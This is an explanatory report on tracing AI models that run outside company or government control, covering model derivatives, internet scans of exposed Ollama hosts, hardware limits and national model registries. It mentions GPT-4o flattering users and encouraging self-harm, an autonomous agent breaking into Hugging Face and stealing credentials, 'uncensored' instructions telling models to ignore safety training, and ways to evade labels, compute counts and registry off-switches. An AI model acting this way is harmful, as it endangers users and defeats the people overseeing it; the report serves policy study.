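# Tracing AI models that run outside company, platform and government control

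## What does it mean to trace an AI model, and when does one run out of sight?

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how strongly each unit in the model's network affects the next, and therefore what output the model produces from a given input. In training, a computer runs the network on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the trained model to get outputs, which is called inference, takes far less computing power. Anyone with the file, some free software and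 a machine with enough memory can do it without the developer knowing.

Tracing a model means starting from something it produced, or a harm it helped cause, and identifying the model, its origin and the person responsible. The usual purpose is accountability. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), accountability requires identifiable actors, some means of questioning them, the possibility of consequences, and records that connect actions to people. Tracing can identify the actors and supply the records, but it can't provide a court to question them or impose consequences.

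### Weights, copies and derivatives

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which stays on a company's servers while users send it requests over a network. The company can log or refuse any request. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights the public can download, even if the licence restricts their use. People often call these models "open source", although developers usually keep the training data and training code private. That distinction hardly matters for tracing, because the weights are enough to run the model.

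More importantly, nobody can undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to the hosted GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. A website can delete its copy, but other copies remain on private disks, and people share them through channels ranging from Hugging Face, a large public library of models, to dark-web forums (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Sometimes there is no central copy to delete. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, noted in a 2024 report that Mistral AI had published its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent,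 a protocol in which users' computers pass a file directly to one another.

Copies also change. A derivative is a model made from another model, and the methods of making one leave quite different traces. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which changes the weights. An adapter is a small extra set of weights that the user loads on top of the model, which has a similar effect but leaves the original file unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four bits, which can be small enough to run on a well-equipped desktop instead of a server. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes how a company called Unsloth quantized DeepSeek-R1.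 The full model needs several data-centre servers, but the quantized versions ran on high-end consumer hardware with roughly comparable results.

Distillation complicates tracing because it trains one model on the outputs of another, so no weights pass between them. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 had written. Each of these models has two origins, since its weights are altered Llama or Qwen weights and some of its skill came from R1. The usual word for a model's ancestry, "lineage", suggests a single line of descent, which merging and distillation both break.

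### From an output back to a person

Tracing has four links, and an investigator may establish some without the others. The system link identifies the product or service that produced the output. The model link identifies the model inside that system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, such as GPT-5, behind a chat window and adds filters and web access. The origin link identifies where the model came from, and the operator link identifies who ran it.

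A case from March 2026 involved all four. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had released a model named Composer 2 without disclosing what it was built from. The system was never in doubt. To find the model, a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on a local machine and read the identifier in an outgoing request. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reproduces the identifier, which included the letters "kimi-k2p5-rl". That pointed to the origin, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) recounts that users pressed Cursor for an explanation and a vice-president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the origin, adding that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. The operator was a known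 company whose staff answered questions. The tracing succeeded partly by luck, since Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception and a different label would have hidden the connection. When a model runs on a private machine, there may be no request to intercept and nobody to question.

Each link needs different evidence. To establish the system link, an investigator needs a mark in the output or a record at the service. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey of work on AI-made images and video, reports that a fingerprint in the picture may identify a family of generators, while an authenticated service record can narrow the claim to one deployment. Neither identifies who published the picture, and that may not be the person who generated it. Marks are weakest where no service records exist. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk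 Management Framework*, point out that a hosted provider can label everything it serves, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave the label out, or remove it if the developer built it into the model. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, so this point goes against its own interest.

The easiest evidence to get for the model link is an identifier like the one in Cursor's traffic, or the model's own answer when somebody asks what it is. Developers can train a model to give its name and version, but someone else can fine-tune it to give another. Without access to the model, an investigator can examine only its behaviour and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an example in which a regulator without such access builds a stand-in model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell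 whether the cause lies in the model or in what people fed into it.

Tracing an unknown model's origin requires comparing its weights or outputs with those of known candidates. Casper and colleagues ask which model it is and how it has been modified since release. People can defeat the available methods, but these are still informative in many cases, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

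Most evidence for the operator link comes from accounts, payments, network addresses, witnesses and confiscated computers, not from machine learning. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a technical method for tracing AI agents, systems that take actions online by themselves. An AI vendor and an authorised investigator use a canary, a planted marker, to recover the session and account behind an agent's behaviour. This works only for models that a vendor hosts, because an operator who runs the weights at home has no vendor or account to trace.

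So establishing one link may not establish the next. If an investigator proves that a threatening letter came from gpt-oss-120b, everyone with a copy of the model is still a suspect. Police who seize a laptop while someone is using it to run a model have the operator, but may never learn what the model was derived from. On controlled infrastructure, a single log entry can establish most of these links. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a test environment under Finnish law, describes logs that tie a model run to a user's identity, a time, a dataset and a model version.

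A government registry collects answers to the same questions in advance by requiring developers or providers to enter their models, systems or services in an official list. Software companies also keep what they call model registries, but these are version-control tools that help engineers see which data each version was trained on and which version is in use. Ojewale and colleagues observe that tools for this kind of tracking serve developers and often omit who approved a change and why. Commercial products with wider governance features, such as IBM FactSheets and Google Vertex AI, rely on proprietary standards, according to *AI Model Passport* (2025), which proposes a common format for health care. A company decides what to enter in its own registry, and a person who downloads a model to a home computer has no reason to keep one.

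### Five ways to run a model

The amount of evidence depends largely on where the model runs. In the table, a third-party host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. A rented server is a bare machine on which customers install whatever software they choose.

| Way of running | Who can see the user? | Who can see which model it is? | Who can see the content? | Who can stop it? |
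|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for one user or for everyone |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | The host | The host; the developer has at most a legal claim |
| Rented server | The server company knows its customer, but not the customer's own users | Usually only the customer | Usually only the customer | The customer, or the server company by ending the rental |
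| One's own networked machine | The operator; an internet provider sees a subscriber and a connection | The operator, and outsiders if the machine is left open to the internet | The operator; other websites see only what reaches them | The operator, or authorities who seize the machine; cutting the connection leaves the model running |
| Offline machine | The operator and people nearby | The operator | The operator | The operator, or whoever takes the machine away |

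The table shows the most that each party could know if it tried. In practice a party may know less, because a host may keep no logs, and a user may sign up under a false name or with somebody else's card.

A model runs outside controlled infrastructure when no company, platform or authority other than the operator records its use or can stop it. An offline machine fits this description fully. Sokhansanj writes that outsiders cannot monitor local AI without hacking into the machine. A networked machine nearly fits, although internet scans find some that their owners have left exposed. A rented server fits only partly. The company that owns it knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can switch them off. But it usually doesn't know whether those chips are running Llama, a stripped-down derivative of Llama or a weather simulation. Goemans, Altman and colleagues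 (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest that content checks on customers who run their own inference on rented hardware might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, a family of techniques for processing data, and proving facts about the processing, without exposing the data itself. Being "outside" is therefore a matter of degree, and the same machine may be easier to trace to its operator than to the model it runs.

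One model can also move through every row of the table. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened broader access, including through its API, and finally published the full weights. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could monitor how the model was used and withdraw access. Its own service still kept logs afterwards, but anyone could avoid them by running a copy elsewhere.

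### What makes a checkpoint

Even an offline model has a history, since somebody had to download or copy the file and obtain a machine to run it on. Its output may also have to reach a bank, a website or a laboratory before it has any effect. Some of these steps can serve as checkpoints, which are points that models or their users must pass and where the law can require an identifiable party to check, record or refuse.

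Many checkpoints have been proposed, and it is easy to make one sound good, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each. What event does it make visible, such as a download, a rental or a payment? Which party can a government require to act on that event? What share of all use passes through the checkpoint? What can people who avoid it still do?

Server rental is one point at which AI use can be tracked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which server companies count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The duty to count would fall on companies with known addresses. The share of AI use this would cover is harder to estimate. The NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres,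 so the count would include much of their use but very little of the use of models that fit on a laptop. A customer refused by one company can also spread the work over several companies or countries to avoid the count.

That customer could also stop renting and run a small quantized model at home. The checkpoint could then no longer be used to trace them, but they would have a weaker model, which may be a useful result if the worry is about the strongest ones. Someone who removes a label from an open-weight model's output, however, avoids the checkpoint and still has the whole model.

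## How much AI runs outside, and what can outsiders see of it?

Nobody has counted the people who run AI models on their own machines. The operators of a download site can see how often people downloaded a file, but not whether they ran it once, ran it every day or deleted it. The best direct evidence comes from machines whose owners have left them open to the internet, by choice or by mistake, because anyone can find those machines by scanning for them.

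### Machines that are open to the internet

Most of the scans look for Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer. The most detailed is *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS, a security research team, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that answered as Ollama) in 130 countries. Many hosts were reachable only briefly, so the number open on any given day was much smaller than 175,108. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts exactly once, while about 23,000 (13%) turned up more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

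A stranger who contacts an exposed host can learn quite a lot about the model. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used only two kinds of request, one for the list of installed models and one for the model currently running. SentinelLABS also collected each model's size, format and stated abilities. Just over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code, fetch a file or contact a website. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in its data because a stranger could make the machine do things as well as write text. The figure counts all hosts that would accept tool-calling requests, whether or not their operators had connected any tools.

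Learning who the operator is is harder. The type of network an internet address belongs to gives a first hint. When SentinelLABS sorted hosts by network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, 32% were on large cloud companies' networks and another 32% were on telecom or residential networks. So a large minority of the hosts, and perhaps most, were in homes or offices, where no cloud company can switch them off.

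The researchers could not classify 16% of hosts by tier or 19% by network type, and they describe nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That probably overstates the problem for police, because an address on an unclassified network still belongs to a registered company, which may know its customer. It probably understates the problem for everyone else, because classifying a host shows only that it is on, for example, a German home connection. The customer's name is in the internet provider's records, and outsiders need legal authority to get it.

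Although the operators are scattered, the models they run are concentrated in a few families. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, ranked first, second and third whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. About 72% of the files it saw, quantized or not, were in 4-bit formats, and one of those formats appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", meaning that responsibility for running the models is spread over thousands of households and server rooms, which all depend on what a few developers decide to release.

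A registry covering a dozen developers would include the original versions of most models on these machines, even if it missed later modifications. But identifying the model would still leave many possible operators, since SentinelLABS found both Llama and Qwen2 on each of 40,694 hosts.

### What the scans miss

Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless the user changes a setting, according to its documentation and SentinelLABS. Scans therefore find only the hosts whose operators changed that setting or put the program behind something that forwards outside traffic. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 155,423 Ollama hosts found in April 2025. It describes Ollama as public by default, and if that were so, that figure might be close to a full count.

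Nobody knows how large the visible fraction is, but it can be roughly estimated. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that more than 8.9 million developers used Ollama each month. That was twice the January figure, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools*, which implies about 4.5 million users in January. All the hosts SentinelLABS saw would equal about 4% of that January estimate, and its persistent core about 0.5%. These percentages indicate only the order of magnitude, because some users run models in Ollama's cloud, some own several machines, and the scan added up hosts over many months.

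The scans also disagree with one another. The April 2026 survey of exposed European machines gives a worldwide total of about 25,000 Ollama hosts, taken from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cisco's security researchers had found 1,139 by the same method seven months earlier. A month after the survey, the security company Cyera estimated roughly 300,000, according to NewMaxx (2026), *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*. Ollama was growing quickly, but not twelvefold in a month, so most of the difference between the survey's figure and Cyera's must come from method. One cause is the choice of port, the numbered channel on which a program listens. Censys' *Ollama Drama* had earlier counted 10,600 hosts, more than a quarter of which were not on Ollama's usual port, and a search limited to that port would have missed them. Home internet addresses also change,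 so a long scan that identifies machines by address can count one laptop several times.

Other programs do the same job as Ollama. Hou and colleagues searched for 15 tools and found 320,102 exposed services, including 6,077 running vLLM, which is popular on servers, and 4,234 running llama.cpp, which is popular on personal computers. The total is not a count of AI models, because it includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general tool for writing code, and 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat window that people often install on top of Ollama.

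None of the scans recorded what people asked the models. The Ollama company says it does not see the prompts of people who run models locally. A break-in can sometimes reveal these prompts. In May 2026 Cyera disclosed a flaw that let a stranger extract pieces of an exposed server's memory, including other users' conversations, with three requests. Ollama had released a fix in February, but only the servers' operators could install it.

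### What fits on a home computer

Since a scan can't find most local models, it helps to ask which models could be running on a private machine at all. The main limit is memory. The weights must fit in it, and the space they need is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 14 billion weights stored at 4 bits each needs about 7 GB (14 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 7 billion bytes). A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 GB at the same precision.

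| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | A good laptop or a mid-range gaming card |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 20 GB | A top gaming card with 32 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a desktop with unusually large memory |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with many cards |

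Running a model takes somewhat more memory than the formula gives. The cache of the conversation so far and the software itself also take up memory, and formats labelled 4-bit use slightly more than 4 bits per weight on average. Ollama's documentation shows a 70-billion-weight model taking up 42 GB, where the formula gives 35. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, 6.6 GB of cache and 2 GB for the software, and concluded that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB, can hold a model of about 40 billion weights. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Epoch estimates that a reasoning model writing 20,000 tokens (word fragments) before it finishes needs about 15 GB of cache, which would lower the card's limit to roughly 25 billion weights.

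The SentinelLABS data fit this arithmetic. Models of 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size, on 26% of hosts, and smaller ones were nearly as common. But the boundary between models that run on home computers and those that need a server is blurred, because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Sokhansanj explains that a user can keep the busiest part on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. This slows the model down, which would bother someone chatting with it but perhaps not someone who leaves it working overnight.

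A model's size matters for tracing because it affects who else is involved in running it. Someone who wants to run a trillion-weight model has to either rent a server from a supplier, who will have a customer record, or buy equipment that few private individuals own. A 14-billion-weight model runs on a gaming computer that somebody may have bought years ago.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

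The best models people can download are only months behind the best hosted ones, so it matters how large they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured.

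Averages over time avoid this problem. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Its test favoured open models, because it counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. For cybersecurity skills, which matter more than most for misuse, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, and put it four to seven months behind. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

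All these estimates rest on benchmarks and probably understate the gap. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Closed companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

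Open-weight models that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best models that fit on one gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the exact figures may have changed since. The lag was shortest on a combined index of tests (6.3 months) and longest in a ranking based on users' votes (12.4 months). Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

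If gaps like these persist, a capability that only hosted models have today will be available within a year to anyone who rents a server, and not long after that to people with a good gaming computer. Until then, anyone who wants the capability has to use a hosted service, which can log and refuse requests. How much this delay helps depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the stronger model first to find and repair flaws. The delay helps less against harms that have no equivalent repair, such as fake intimate pictures of a classmate, which last year's model can already make well enough.

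### Why people run models themselves

Most reasons for running a model locally are unrelated to avoiding the law. Sokhansanj's review puts privacy first. Medical researchers have used local models to remove names from radiology reports without the reports leaving the hospital. Lawyers worry that a hosted service's logs could expose confidential advice, or even cause a client to lose the right to keep it out of court. Running a model locally can also save money because there is no fee per request, though the saving depends on whether the user had to buy a better computer.

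Reliability and independence are overlapping reasons to run a model locally. A hosted provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse a topic, and some people live under governments that censor or monitor hosted services. A local model keeps working when the connection fails. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even with no signal. It also describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them.

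In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model library, and copied several of its credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company during this analysis.

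The case is a good argument against treating local use as suspicious in itself. It also shows a problem with requiring every operator to report to an outsider. Hospitals, law firms and Hugging Face can all keep internal logs, but they chose local models partly so that nobody else would have a record of what they asked.

### How much misuse is local?

Researchers know that local models can do harmful work. Sokhansanj cites a study in which older models that run on home computers, including Llama 2 and Mistral, wrote election disinformation that readers could not tell from human writing more than half the time. More recently, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 needs a server, but people can run it without Z.AI's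 permission.

Nobody can say how much actual misuse involves local models. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2025 that such misuse is hard to track, that research had concentrated on closed models, and that the evidence on local ones was limited and mostly extrapolated. Companies that host models can find criminals and state-backed groups among their users because they can read the requests, and some publish what they find. When someone runs a model at home, no provider can see or report the misuse. The larger number of published cases involving hosted models therefore doesn't show that hosted misuse is more common.

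Investigators who find harm often can't identify the model involved. Sokhansanj describes a survey that found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024. The survey identified the model in only a few cases, where the creators openly said they had used ChatGPT. Hugging Face had far better evidence, a full log of the intruder's actions. But when it published its disclosure, it still did not know whether the agent ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an open-weight model without restrictions.

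SentinelLABS's scans found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to ignore its safety training. That is about one in 870 hosts, and the true number is higher because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the machines. The count is a poor measure of misuse, because an operator may have a lawful reason to remove restrictions, such as writing violent fiction or studying an attack, and a criminal could write phishing emails with an unmodified model.

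The person who misuses a model on an exposed machine may not be the one who runs it. SentinelLABS warns that a criminal can send work to somebody else's open host for free and without an account. If the model has tools, it may also contact websites from that host, and the traffic will appear to come from an ordinary household. An investigator who follows the address would find the owner of a badly configured computer, who may have no record of the stranger's requests.

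## What do model registries record, and what do they achieve?

A model registry starts with whoever builds a model or sells access to it, while internet scans start from a machine already running a model and work back towards its operator. A registry's usefulness for a model on somebody's laptop depends on which facts an entry must contain and who has to file it.

### The case for a national registry

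In the summer of 2023, governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them about their models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country set up a registry and require developers to enter the largest models in it. Governments already use registries for corporations, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. The government would keep the descriptions confidential, and a developer who lied could lose the registration.

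The proposal also made it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so losing registration would hurt a developer. Customers would help enforce this by asking for proof of registration before they paid, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Developers would give their legal name, registered address and emergency contact, along with each model's number of weights, the computing power used to train it, and the amount, type and origin of its training data. They would also describe the model's general architecture, the security around its weights, the tests they had run and the results, how they watched for problems after release, and which parts of the model were open. Most of this would stay confidential, because competitors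 could copy some of it and some could help people build dangerous models. The public would get a searchable list of registered models, each with its own identifier.

A model would have to be on the list if it met any one of four conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- it learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens of text;
- it uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when it runs;
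- it took at least 10²³ operations to train, and either its training data came mainly from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or somebody has shown that it makes harm in such a field easier.

McKernon and colleagues set these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. They would have preferred to measure what models can do, but thought the available tests were too unreliable.

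The numbers leave out most of the models that people run at home. A common rule of thumb for the work of training a model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 14 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 14 billion × 20 trillion), or about a sixtieth of the general threshold. It would also be well below the limits on tokens and weights, so it would have to be registered only if it met the dangerous-field condition. Yet models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common on the exposed machines that SentinelLABS found.

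McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a "family" of models and describe only its most capable members in full. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded those members by about 20% in size, computing power, data or some dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would only add its name. A model small enough to run on a laptop would therefore be listed, at least by name, if a larger model in its family was registered. The developer would have no reason to list versions made by other people.

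### Notice without a veto

Under this design, developers would register a model before giving the public access to it and check the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during development, as the US does for new drugs. They decided against it because early entries would be unreliable and developers would have to file paperwork for many models they never released.

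Registering a hosted model just before release is early enough, because the developer can still restrict the model if the government later learns of a danger. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once its weights are public, so any intervention has to come before release. McKernon and colleagues recognise this, and expect later laws to require stronger proof of safety before developers release such models. But they deliberately left licences and mandatory standards out of the registry, because they thought safety testing was too immature to enforce and feared that licensing would slow the industry down. A developer could therefore file a complete entry and publish the weights the same day, and the registry would have no power to stop it.

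Hadfield (2026) suggests in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration could also work as an "off-switch". If buyers must check that a model is registered, the government can quickly stop the model's commercial use by suspending its registration. The check might run automatically every time a customer's software sends the model a request. Hadfield would apply the same principle to AI agents, through a separate register.

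This kind of off-switch works well for hosted models. On a private machine, though, the model would have to get permission from a government server before each answer, and whoever controls the machine could delete that step or unplug the network cable. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads weights for its own internal work should have to check the register. Hadfield writes that this depends on the risk, and that open-weight models were still considerably smaller than GPT-4. That is no longer very reassuring, because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by about three months.

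The duty on users has also shrunk with each version. In 2023 it covered companies, governments and individuals who bought a model's services. The 2024 proposal still allowed fines on individuals, but said that prosecuting members of the public would probably waste public money, and relied on businesses to do the checking. By 2026 Hadfield was writing about commercial purchasers. Someone who downloads a model for free and runs it at home buys nothing, so even the 2023 version probably would not have reached them in practice.

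### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one list for AI systems and another for AI models. The list of systems is a database of "high-risk" products and services, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database, the company that puts a system on the market or into use, called the provider, has to prove its identity, register itself and then fill in a form for each system. It attaches the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most entries will be public, but only certain authorities will see those in some security-related areas. Systems that help run infrastructure such as water or electricity go into national databases instead.

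The Act's annex on registration lists the information providers must enter, including their contact details and the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of how it works and whether it is still on sale. The form has no field for the general-purpose model the system uses. If a company built a recruitment tool on downloaded Qwen weights, an unfairly rejected applicant could find the tool and the company in the database, but would have to ask the company which model it used.

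Under the EU AI Act, most users of high-risk systems don't have to register. A public authority that uses one must, but a private employer that buys the same tool need not. A company that builds such a tool for its own use must also register, because the Act treats it as the provider. Internal use alone therefore doesn't exempt a system from the European rules, although it does from the Chinese ones.

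The list of models is much shorter. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of these models. Developers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify anyone. They normally have to keep technical documents for regulators and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. The Act lifts both duties for models released with public weights under a free and open-source licence. Training the 14-billion-weight model in the example above took about a sixth of 10²⁵ operations. If its developer was in Shenzhen and released it under such a licence, European authorities might have no file on it and no EU representative to contact.

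### When does European registration begin?

The duty to register high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. The main requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

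The regulation did not postpone the article containing the duty to register. In *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Henning (2026) reported for Euractiv that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026, although the Commission did not expect the database to be running until the second half of 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* likewise records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from the original date.

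There is a good counterargument. Lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that defines a high-risk system and sets out the requirements a provider must declare it has met when it registers. On this reading, the Act currently requires companies to register a category of system that has no legal definition yet. Under either reading, an authority seems very unlikely to fine a company for not registering in a database that does not exist.

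Lawmakers also argued about whether providers should have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk label. A system used in a sensitive area can avoid that label if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the provider makes that judgement itself. The Commission proposed ending the registration requirement for these providers in November 2025, but the Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry had largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole.

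The critics had a strong case, because regulators need to find providers that wrongly decide their systems are harmless, and without an entry a regulator might not know that such a system exists. The compromise was a shorter form, in which providers no longer have to summarise why they think the system is not high-risk or list the countries where they sell it. They must still write down their full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it, but the public will see only which exception the provider claimed.

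The database will have gaps even after it opens. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for use by public authorities, whose providers have until August 2030 to comply. If one unit is sold before the rules take effect, later units of the same design are also exempt. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this rewards companies for rushing their riskier systems to market.

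### Personal use in Europe

The AI Act imposes no obligations on people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a model at home, even to write threats, does not have to register it. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers using a system for this purpose, but only by a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude personal use. A company that sells a "nudifying" app is therefore breaking the Act, but a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate on a home computer probably isn't. The teenager may well be breaking criminal law, which the Act leaves in place, but nobody will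 find them through a database of AI systems.

### China's filing system

China has the longest-running national scheme, which McKernon and colleagues trace to rules announced in 2021. These rules require providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required both a filing and a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence or mobilise people in this way.

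The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have completed the process. The reported total was 988 as of 30 June 2026. Apps that only call a model that someone else has filed go through a simpler local registration and must show users the model's name and filing number.

That last rule, unlike the European database, connects a product to the model inside it. In the Cursor case, a developer had to intercept network traffic to learn that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Under the Chinese rule, an app that simply passed requests to Kimi would have to disclose this on its product page. But Composer 2 was an altered version of Kimi K2.5, and a company that files an altered model as its own can put its own name on it.

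The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A factory can run Qwen on its own servers, and a student can run it in a dormitory, without adding to the 988. Alibaba publishes Qwen weights for anyone to download, but the filing for its Chinese chat service does not extend to those copies.

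### The United States: reports in place of a register

Hadfield finds no AI-specific registration scheme in the United States. AI companies register as businesses, and some products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have their own registers.

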